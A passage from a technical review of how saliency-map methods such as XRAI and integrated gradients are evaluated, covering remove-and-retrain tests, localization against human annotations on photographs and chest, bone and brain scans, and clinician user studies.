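Another approach is to retrain the network on images with the pixels removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Sara Hooker and colleagues, introduced this test, called remove and retrain (ROAR), on which SWAG did well. If a map is good, removing the pixels it ranks highest should lower the retrained network's accuracy. On artificial data, accuracy held steady until 75 percent of the features were gone and the test began to remove informative ones.

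Ordinary IG does poorly on ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that, on CIFAR-10, the retrained network kept its original accuracy until IG had removed 70 percent of the pixels. Grad-CAM's smooth maps did much better. The paper suggests that smoothness may have helped, and tests this by smoothing the maps from its own method, which raised that method's result to about the level of Grad-CAM's.

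That experiment matters for grouping because smoothing a finished map adds no information about the network. Smoothing may remove noise, but it also makes the test remove connected areas, which improves scores on retraining tests. XRAI would probably benefit from this too. Kim and colleagues also got a good ROAR result by changing IG's path so that coarse shapes appear before fine texture. After they removed half of the pixels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30 percent, lower than with any other method they compared.

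Averaging over noise can also do well. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) reports that a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients is among the best methods on ROAR. As with the planted backgrounds, squaring may account for some of this. EG did less well in *GANMEX* (2020), which tested explanations of why a network chose one class over a particular other class. Baselines from the other class, either generated or taken from the training data, did better than EG or a zero baseline. This fits the task, since the explanation is meant to compare the chosen class with that particular class.

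Retraining weakens ROAR as a test of faithfulness, because the new network is not the one that the map explains. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee give the example of two highly correlated features, which are common in photographs. If the original network uses only one of them, a faithful map would rank that one first. But after its removal, a new network can learn to use the other feature and remain just as accurate, so ROAR would give the faithful map a poor score.

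The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that detects whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map removes the object, but a retrained network can read the answer from the position of the hole. To describe this in general, let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the image after filling the holes. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

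I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class in the filled image, which limits the retrained network's accuracy. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information the mask gives about the class. The last term offsets the second if the filled image hides the mask, but it is zero if the holes are plainly visible. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) defines ROAR with a fixed fill value of 0, which makes the holes visible.

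XRAI is particularly vulnerable to this problem. If it selects a bird precisely, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a new network could learn to recognise the silhouette. Accuracy would then stay high, and XRAI would score poorly even though its outline was good. ROAR also gives an advantage to connected regions, which has the opposite effect, so it is hard to predict whether ROAR overrates or underrates XRAI overall.

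In the remove and debias (ROAD) test, Rong and colleagues fill each hole with a mixture of the surrounding pixels plus a little noise, which makes the mask harder to detect. With ROAR, the ranking of IG and two SmoothGrad variants of it depended on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first, whereas ROAD ranked them consistently. ROAD also gave similar results with and without retraining, so they could skip retraining and save up to 99 percent of the computation. The filling should work well for the small gaps that IG leaves, but a large XRAI segment would become a smooth patch whose outline a network might still recognise.

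### When criteria for faithfulness disagree

Some of the tests measure different things, so better replacement values would not make them all agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine eight criteria, including the insertion test. A map does well on some if removing the selected features lowers the score, on others if those features are enough to keep the score high, and on others if the attributions predict how much the score changes. The three researchers prove that criteria from these groups can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

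For example, suppose a photograph contains two traffic lights and a road sign. Either light alone adds 0.6 to the score, a second light adds nothing, and the sign adds 0.4. One explanation selects the left light and another selects the sign. Keeping only the light gives a score of 0.6, while keeping only the sign gives 0.4, so the light is the better explanation when the test keeps the selected part. But removing the light leaves the score at 1, while removing the sign lowers it to 0.6, so the sign is better when the test removes the selected part. Both results are correct, and the disagreement is not due to measurement error.

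Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" does not fully specify what an explanation must get right, and that the criterion has to be chosen according to how the explanation will be used. They apply this to the notices in which US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, where the law and the purpose of the notice settle some of the choices but leave others open. Their framework assumes a fixed model, so it does not cover ROAR.

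The same reasoning applies to saliency maps. Finding which part of a photograph is enough for a classification takes an insertion test such as PIC, but to check whether the classifier depends on a watermark, one has to remove the watermark and see whether the score falls. If the dog in the photograph is also enough for the classification, an XRAI map that shows only the dog could do very well on PIC and still miss the watermark.

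## Comparison with human annotations and use on medical images

Localization tests leave the photograph intact, which avoids both out-of-distribution images and the choice of a replacement value. People outline the object, and the test measures how well the high attributions fall inside the outline. But the outline only records where people see the object, which may not be the part the network used.

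### What overlap can show

A common localization score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random pixel inside the outline has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it, with ties counting half. A random map scores 0.5, and a map that covers the object exactly scores 1.

Suppose a network recognises goldfinches only by the head, which makes up a tenth of the bird. A perfectly faithful map marks the head and gives every other pixel zero. A random pixel from the bird outranks a background pixel one time in ten and ties with it otherwise, so the AUC against a human annotation of the whole bird is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A map of the whole bird scores 1, although nine tenths of the pixels it marks did not affect the network's output. If the network relied on a bird feeder instead, the faithful map would score below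 0.5.

Overlap with human annotations is better evidence that a map is right when experimenters know that the network depends on the object, as with the coloured shapes in CLEVR-XAI. With ordinary photographs, low overlap could mean that the network used the background or that the map is wrong. Comparing two maps of the same network is less ambiguous, because any difference must come from the methods. But the map with the higher overlap may simply follow the photograph more closely.

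Averaging over segments can raise the AUC a lot without adding any information about the network. Suppose the attributions on a bird are higher than those on the background by a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel noise. Ranking single pixels then gives an AUC of 0.56. If segments of 400 pixels follow the bird's outline and the noise is independent between pixels, ranking segments by their averages gives an AUC above 0.99. If the noise instead has a correlation of 0.1 between pixels in the same segment, the AUC is about 0.67.

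This improvement could come from a real reduction in noise, but grouping can also raise the AUC while making the map less faithful. If no colour edge separates the goldfinch's head from its body, the only available segment may be the whole bird. XRAI would then rank the whole bird first because of the head's attributions, and the AUC would rise from 0.55 to 1.

### XRAI on ImageNet

Kapishnikov and colleagues ran localization tests on ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. Besides AUC, they report the F1 score and the mean absolute error between the map and the outline:

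| Method | AUC | F1 | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.219 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.223 |
| IG, black and white | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.216 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.194 |
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.149 |

Averaging over four random baselines did not improve the AUC over a single black baseline, and averaging over black and white improved it by only 0.019. Yet the same four random baselines had clearly raised the SIC on ResNet50. The averaged maps may highlight pixels that help the network without covering the object better, or they may score higher on SIC for some other reason.

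Grouping made a much larger difference, with XRAI's AUC 0.107 higher than that of the black and white attributions it starts from. XRAI's AUC is also much higher than Grad-CAM's, although the two methods scored almost the same on the performance information curves. This is probably because Grad-CAM's coarse patches spill over the edges of objects, which lowers its score more in a test against outlines than in a test of whether the network can still classify the picture correctly.

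Kapishnikov and colleagues note that the methods rank similarly on both kinds of test, and suggest using their curves as a substitute for localization when a dataset has no outlines. But the agreement is loose. Grad-CAM beat XRAI and random baselines beat black and white ones on SIC with ResNet50, while both orders are reversed on localization. They did not include a map with random scores on XRAI's segments in either test.

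ImageNet may also suit XRAI unusually well, because most of its photographs show one prominent object. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* makes this point after an experiment that also included scenes. Participants classified pictures from small regions that XRAI, Grad-CAM or other people had selected. They were slower and made more errors with XRAI's regions than with those that people had selected. XRAI tended to select uniform areas with clear edges in indoor scenes, and trees in pictures of wheat fields.

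The paper attributes this preference to XRAI's segmentation, which is plausible. However, the network might have used the trees. People struggle to recognise a wheat field from a tree, but the experiment cannot show whether the trees were also uninformative to the network.

### Locating disease on chest X-rays

Medical images are a harder test because abnormalities can be small and faint. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One has 10,675 images, with outlines around each pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall. The other has 14,863 images, with boxes around areas of pneumonia. The methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, IG, a smoothed version of IG, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, a combination of the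 previous two, and XRAI.

Arun and colleagues tested saliency maps from networks trained only to classify X-rays as normal or abnormal. They compared these maps with the output of networks trained on the annotations, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia. They also compared them with the average of all the annotations in the training and validation sets, which is the same for every patient and uses neither the X-ray nor the classifier.

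Their main score was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It averages the share of selected pixels that are really abnormal as the selection grows to include the whole abnormality. A random map scores about the fraction of the image that the abnormality covers, so scores for small abnormalities are low. Here are the results for XRAI and IG:

| Map | Pneumothorax, AUPRC | Pneumothorax, AUC | Pneumonia, AUPRC | Pneumonia, AUC |
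|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.224 | 0.800 | 0.519 | 0.890 |
| IG | below 0.142 | 0.669 | below 0.465 | 0.787 |
| Average annotation | 0.142 | 0.730 | 0.465 | 0.886 |
| U-Net or RetinaNet | 0.404 | 0.874 | 0.596 | 0.947 |

XRAI was the best saliency method on both collections and the only one to beat the average annotation significantly. It did so even though Google advises against using it on X-rays, where edges are weak. But for pneumonia its AUC was only slightly higher than the average annotation's, at 0.890 against 0.886. Lungs are in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a map that marks the usual location can score well. XRAI's scores also varied widely between patients. For pneumothorax, the standard deviation of its AUPRC was 0.240, larger than the mean.

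The specialised networks did better than every saliency map, which is unsurprising because they were trained on the annotations. Arun and colleagues recommend using such a network when the aim is to locate disease. That is sound advice, but the gap does not show that the saliency maps were unfaithful. Patients with a pneumothorax often have a chest tube to drain the air, and a classifier can learn to recognise the tube. Much of the tube may lie outside the outlined area, as Arun and colleagues point out, so a map that correctly showed the classifier's reliance on it would score lower.

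Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a similar result from a chest X-ray benchmark by Adriel Saporta and colleagues. They tested seven saliency methods, including IG but not XRAI, on ten conditions, and the maps were worse overall than human experts at locating the abnormalities.

### Comparing maps from different networks

Arun and colleagues' other three criteria compare pairs of maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how similar two images are in brightness, contrast and structure. Identical images score 1, and images with no structure in common score 0.

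To test sensitivity to the model, they randomized the network's weights layer by layer and compared the final map with the original. A method passed if these two maps were less similar than the trained network's maps of two different X-rays. To test repeatability, they compared maps from two separately trained copies of InceptionV3. To test reproducibility, they compared maps from InceptionV3 with maps from DenseNet121, which has a different architecture. The pass mark for both of these tests was an SSIM of 0.5.

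| Maps compared | XRAI, pneumothorax | XRAI, pneumonia | IG, pneumothorax | IG, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same X-ray, trained and random network | 0.814 | 0.723 | 0.306 | 0.230 |
| Different X-rays, same trained network | 0.631 | 0.646 | 0.239 | 0.212 |
| Same X-ray, two trained copies | 0.643 | 0.836 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| Same X-ray, two architectures | 0.487 | 0.754 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |

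XRAI and IG failed the randomization test on both the pneumothorax and pneumonia collections. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax, but only these two failed on pneumonia. IG failed narrowly on pneumonia, at 0.230 against a threshold of 0.212. XRAI failed more clearly, and Arun and colleagues conclude that its maps do not depend on what the model has learned.

That conclusion is too strong. Two XRAI maps of the same X-ray have the same segment borders regardless of which network is used, unlike maps of different X-rays. This makes the threshold hard for XRAI to meet, even if randomizing the weights completely changes the ranking of the segments. IG's factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ has a similar effect.

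The study's localization results also support this reading. XRAI's maps located both diseases significantly better with the trained network than with the random one, so their ranking must depend partly on what the network learned. IG's maps did so for pneumothorax, but the difference for pneumonia was not significant (p = 0.83). On this evidence, training affected XRAI's maps at least as clearly as IG's, although XRAI failed the SSIM test by a wider margin.

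XRAI had the best repeatability and reproducibility of the eight methods. Its repeatability on pneumonia was 0.836, higher than RetinaNet's 0.802, but on pneumothorax it was 0.643, lower than U-Net's 0.976. IG failed both criteria on both collections. Arun and colleagues suggest that combining small regions into larger ones reduces the influence of differences between trained networks.

An SSIM above 0.5 is weak evidence of agreement between XRAI maps, though, because maps of different patients already have an SSIM of more than 0.6. On pneumothorax, two trained copies of the same network gave maps of the same X-ray that were barely more alike (0.643) than maps of two different X-rays (0.631). Maps from different architectures were even less alike. Only the pneumonia results show clear agreement about individual patients.

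In the pneumothorax column, the map from a trained network resembled the map from a random network (SSIM 0.814) more than it resembled the map from another trained network (0.643). Shared segments cannot explain this, since all three maps have them. SSIM evidently depends on some property of the maps other than what the networks have learned, which is a reason to give little weight to either the failures or the passes.

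Repeatability also differs from faithfulness, because two equally accurate networks can use different features, and faithful maps should then differ. The average annotation, used as the map for both networks, would score 1 on repeatability without explaining anything about either network.

### Different verdicts on the same method

In an earlier workshop paper on the pneumonia images, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) flipped labels at random, retrained the network and measured how much the overlap between the maps and the boxes changed. Grad-CAM's overlap fell, but XRAI's barely did. If a network trained on wrong labels still produces XRAI maps that cover the diseased area, much of the overlap probably comes from the anatomy and the segments.

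The workshop paper also found that Grad-CAM gave the most similar maps across architectures, whereas XRAI did best in the longer study. The order of the methods may depend on the measure, since the workshop paper compared pixel rankings and the longer study compared the maps as pictures.

Two studies of arm and hand X-rays show that evaluations of saliency methods can be unstable. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2023) applied the same four criteria to six methods in *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms*. Three radiologists drew boxes around fractures, metal implants and other abnormalities on 638 X-rays. XRAI located them best, with an AUC of 0.863 against 0.755 for Grad-CAM, but failed the weight-randomization test.

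The same group later published a full article, *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024), using the same six methods and the same source of X-rays. This time XRAI, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad went from fail to pass, while the smoothed version of IG went from pass to fail. Only plain gradients and IG passed both times. The other four results probably changed because the researchers scored the test differently.

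The localization result was more stable. XRAI was again the best method, with an AUPRC of 0.590, but the radiologists averaged 0.816 against their own consensus. The 2024 article measured repeatability as the overlap between maps, and IG scored highest at 0.551, just below the radiologists' 0.613. XRAI had the best reproducibility, at 0.502. No method met all four criteria in either version or in Arun and colleagues' longer study.

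The most consistent finding about XRAI is that it leads in localization, on photographs, chest X-rays and images of bones. This is also the finding that grouping pixels into segments could most easily produce without making the maps more faithful to the model.

### When a random mask wins

*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, a 2024 article in BioData Mining, applied performance information curves to brain scans and chest X-rays. The brain scans are 3,064 slices from 233 patients with one of three types of tumour. The chest X-rays come from healthy people and from patients with COVID-19 or other cloudy areas in the lungs. The article includes ScoreCAM, a method related to Grad-CAM that weights a network's internal activation maps by how much each one affects the network's confidence.

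| Method | AIC, brain | SIC, brain | AIC, chest | SIC, chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 0.084 | 0.579 | 0.000 | 0.491 |
| XRAI | 0.033 | 0.574 | 0.055 | 0.610 |
| Guided IG | near 0 | 0.536 | 0.000 | 0.735 |
| IG | near 0 | below 0.536 | 0.000 | 0.711 |
| Random mask | – | 0.705 | – | 0.683 |

The article concludes from the accuracy curves that ScoreCAM and XRAI retain the relevant regions particularly well. They rank first and second on the brain scans, and XRAI ranks first on the chest X-rays. But the highest of these scores is 0.084 out of 1, so the curves are close to zero for every method. In a task with three classes, even random guessing would get some images right. Scores of exactly zero may therefore come from the way the article aggregates the results. For example, if it takes the median of right and wrong answers, the curve stays at zero until more than half are right.

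On the softmax curves, the random mask beat every saliency method on the brain scans and beat XRAI, ScoreCAM and Grad-CAM on the chest X-rays. The article suggests that the random mask may have kept some critical regions by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an average over more than 1,300 brain images.

A change in the horizontal axis probably explains more. Kapishnikov and colleagues measure the information in a partly restored image by its compressed file size. The BioData Mining article instead uses the entropy of the histogram, which counts how many pixels have each brightness:

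H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. The formula does not depend on where the pixels are. An image whose left half is black and right half white has an entropy of 1 bit, and shuffling its pixels into random static leaves the entropy unchanged. The compressed files would differ greatly in size, because a few bytes can describe two plain halves, while static needs about one bit per pixel.

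File size penalises scattered pixels heavily, but histogram entropy does not, which gives a random mask an advantage. If the mask restores a tenth of the pixels, they are spread over the whole scan, so the network gets a sparse sample of sharp pixels from every part, including the tumour. XRAI restores the same number of pixels in a few connected regions and leaves the rest blurred. Many of the random pixels are wasted on the black area around the head, but restoring them hardly changes the histogram, so they add almost nothing to the entropy.

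The chest X-ray scores fit this explanation closely. Guided IG, IG, the random mask and SmoothGrad with IG (0.639) are all grainy, and all four scored higher than XRAI, Grad-CAM (0.594) and the other two methods that mark whole regions. On ImageNet, where file size was the measure of information, the region methods did better by a wide margin. On the brain scans, however, ScoreCAM and XRAI scored above Guided IG, so the measure is probably not the only cause. Still, the choice of information measure seems able to determine whether grouping looks like an improvement.

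The article calls SIC unstable and advises combining it with visual inspection. Its visual inspection of the brain scans favours ScoreCAM and a fast version of XRAI, because their maps concentrate on the tumours. This is a judgement of how plausible the maps look, so it cannot settle which of the conflicting scores is right.

### Dark lesions and black baselines

The choice of baseline matters most when the important feature has the same colour as the baseline. For example, in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained networks to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from two harmless kinds of lesion. Melanomas are often very dark, so IG with a black baseline gives them almost no attribution.

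Suppose the lesion has a brightness of 0.1, the healthy skin around it has a brightness of 0.7, and the average gradient is the same size everywhere. With a black baseline, each skin pixel gets seven times as much attribution as each lesion pixel, and a doctor looking at the map would conclude that the network had ignored the lesion. If we instead average over black and white baselines, with equal gradients on both paths, attribution is proportional to the distance from mid-grey, which is 0.4 for the lesion and 0.2 for the skin. Each lesion pixel then gets twice as much attribution as each skin pixel.

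Black is also a poor substitute for missing information here because it resembles the disease. If the network gave an all-black baseline a melanoma probability of 0.8 and the photograph 0.95, the attributions would sum to only 0.15, because most of the evidence for melanoma would already be in the baseline. The same problem arose with black patches on ultrasound scans.

Margeloiu and colleagues use random noise instead, either uniform or centred on the photograph. Training photographs could also serve as baselines. If their average brightness is 0.6, a linear model with equal weights gives the dark lesion five times as much attribution as the skin. But Margeloiu and colleagues note that their dataset contains only one skin type. If a patient had darker skin, healthy skin would differ strongly from these baselines and could receive large attributions, even if the network treated it as normal.

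The melanoma case is argued from the formula, without measurements comparing baselines. The maps with noise baselines are judged by whether they mark the lesion. Margeloiu and colleagues count maps that highlight hairs as failures, but those maps would be correct if the network had learned to use the hairs. They also found visible differences between the maps of networks trained identically except for the random seed. Again, these differences could come from either the networks or the method.

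The same blind spot could affect chest X-rays, because a pneumothorax is air, which looks dark on an X-ray. In Arun and colleagues' study, IG located pneumothorax less well than pneumonia, with an AUC of 0.669 against 0.787. But XRAI, the average annotation and the specialised networks also did worse on pneumothorax, so it may just be harder to locate.

### Maps without annotations, and maps in use

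Many medical datasets have no outlines. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* describes a tuberculosis detector for chest X-rays of immigrants and refugees bound for the United States. The developers used XRAI and Grad-CAM to show approximately where abnormalities were. They examined a small selection of heatmaps and called this step exploratory because they had no boxes to compare the heatmaps with. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection*, a 2026 study that used Grad-CAM, warns that a map can look anatomically plausible even if the network relied on normal anatomy or an image artefact.

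In such cases, people have to judge the maps, and user studies measure how well they do so. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews 68 studies of people using saliency maps for images. It finds that automated scores typically differ from the results of user studies, and that recent studies have greatly reduced early optimism about the maps' usefulness. A higher insertion score or better overlap is therefore not enough reason to expect a map to help its users.

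Doctors' opinions of the maps also may not reflect how much the maps help them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, reports that clinicians generally rate heatmaps favourably. In one study with 97 participants, they rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust. But in an experiment where 35 neurosurgeons made diagnoses with and without SmoothGrad maps, their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and the map. The review treats the difference between the last two as no improvement. Of the decisions that the surgeons changed because of the explanation, 31 percent became or stayed wrong.

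Results for IG are similar. Arun and colleagues cite an experiment on diabetic eye disease in which clinicians performed no better with saliency maps than with the prediction alone. They also mention that eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, although its maps had hardly changed in Adebayo and colleagues' randomization tests.

These experiments test whether people diagnose better with the maps, not whether the maps are faithful. If a network detects pneumothorax by relying on chest tubes, a faithful map might not help a radiologist find the pneumothorax, but it could help a hospital decide not to buy the software. An unfaithful map that outlines the tumour might improve a diagnosis while hiding a fault in the network.

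An experimenter could test faithfulness by showing users a map and asking them to predict how altering a marked region would change the network's output. Neither the experiment with XRAI's regions nor the one with neurosurgeons did this. The dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues came closer, but it used only maps that score each pixel separately. Repeating the dog-breed experiment with XRAI maps, and with IG maps averaged over several baselines, would show whether either method helps people notice a fault in the network.
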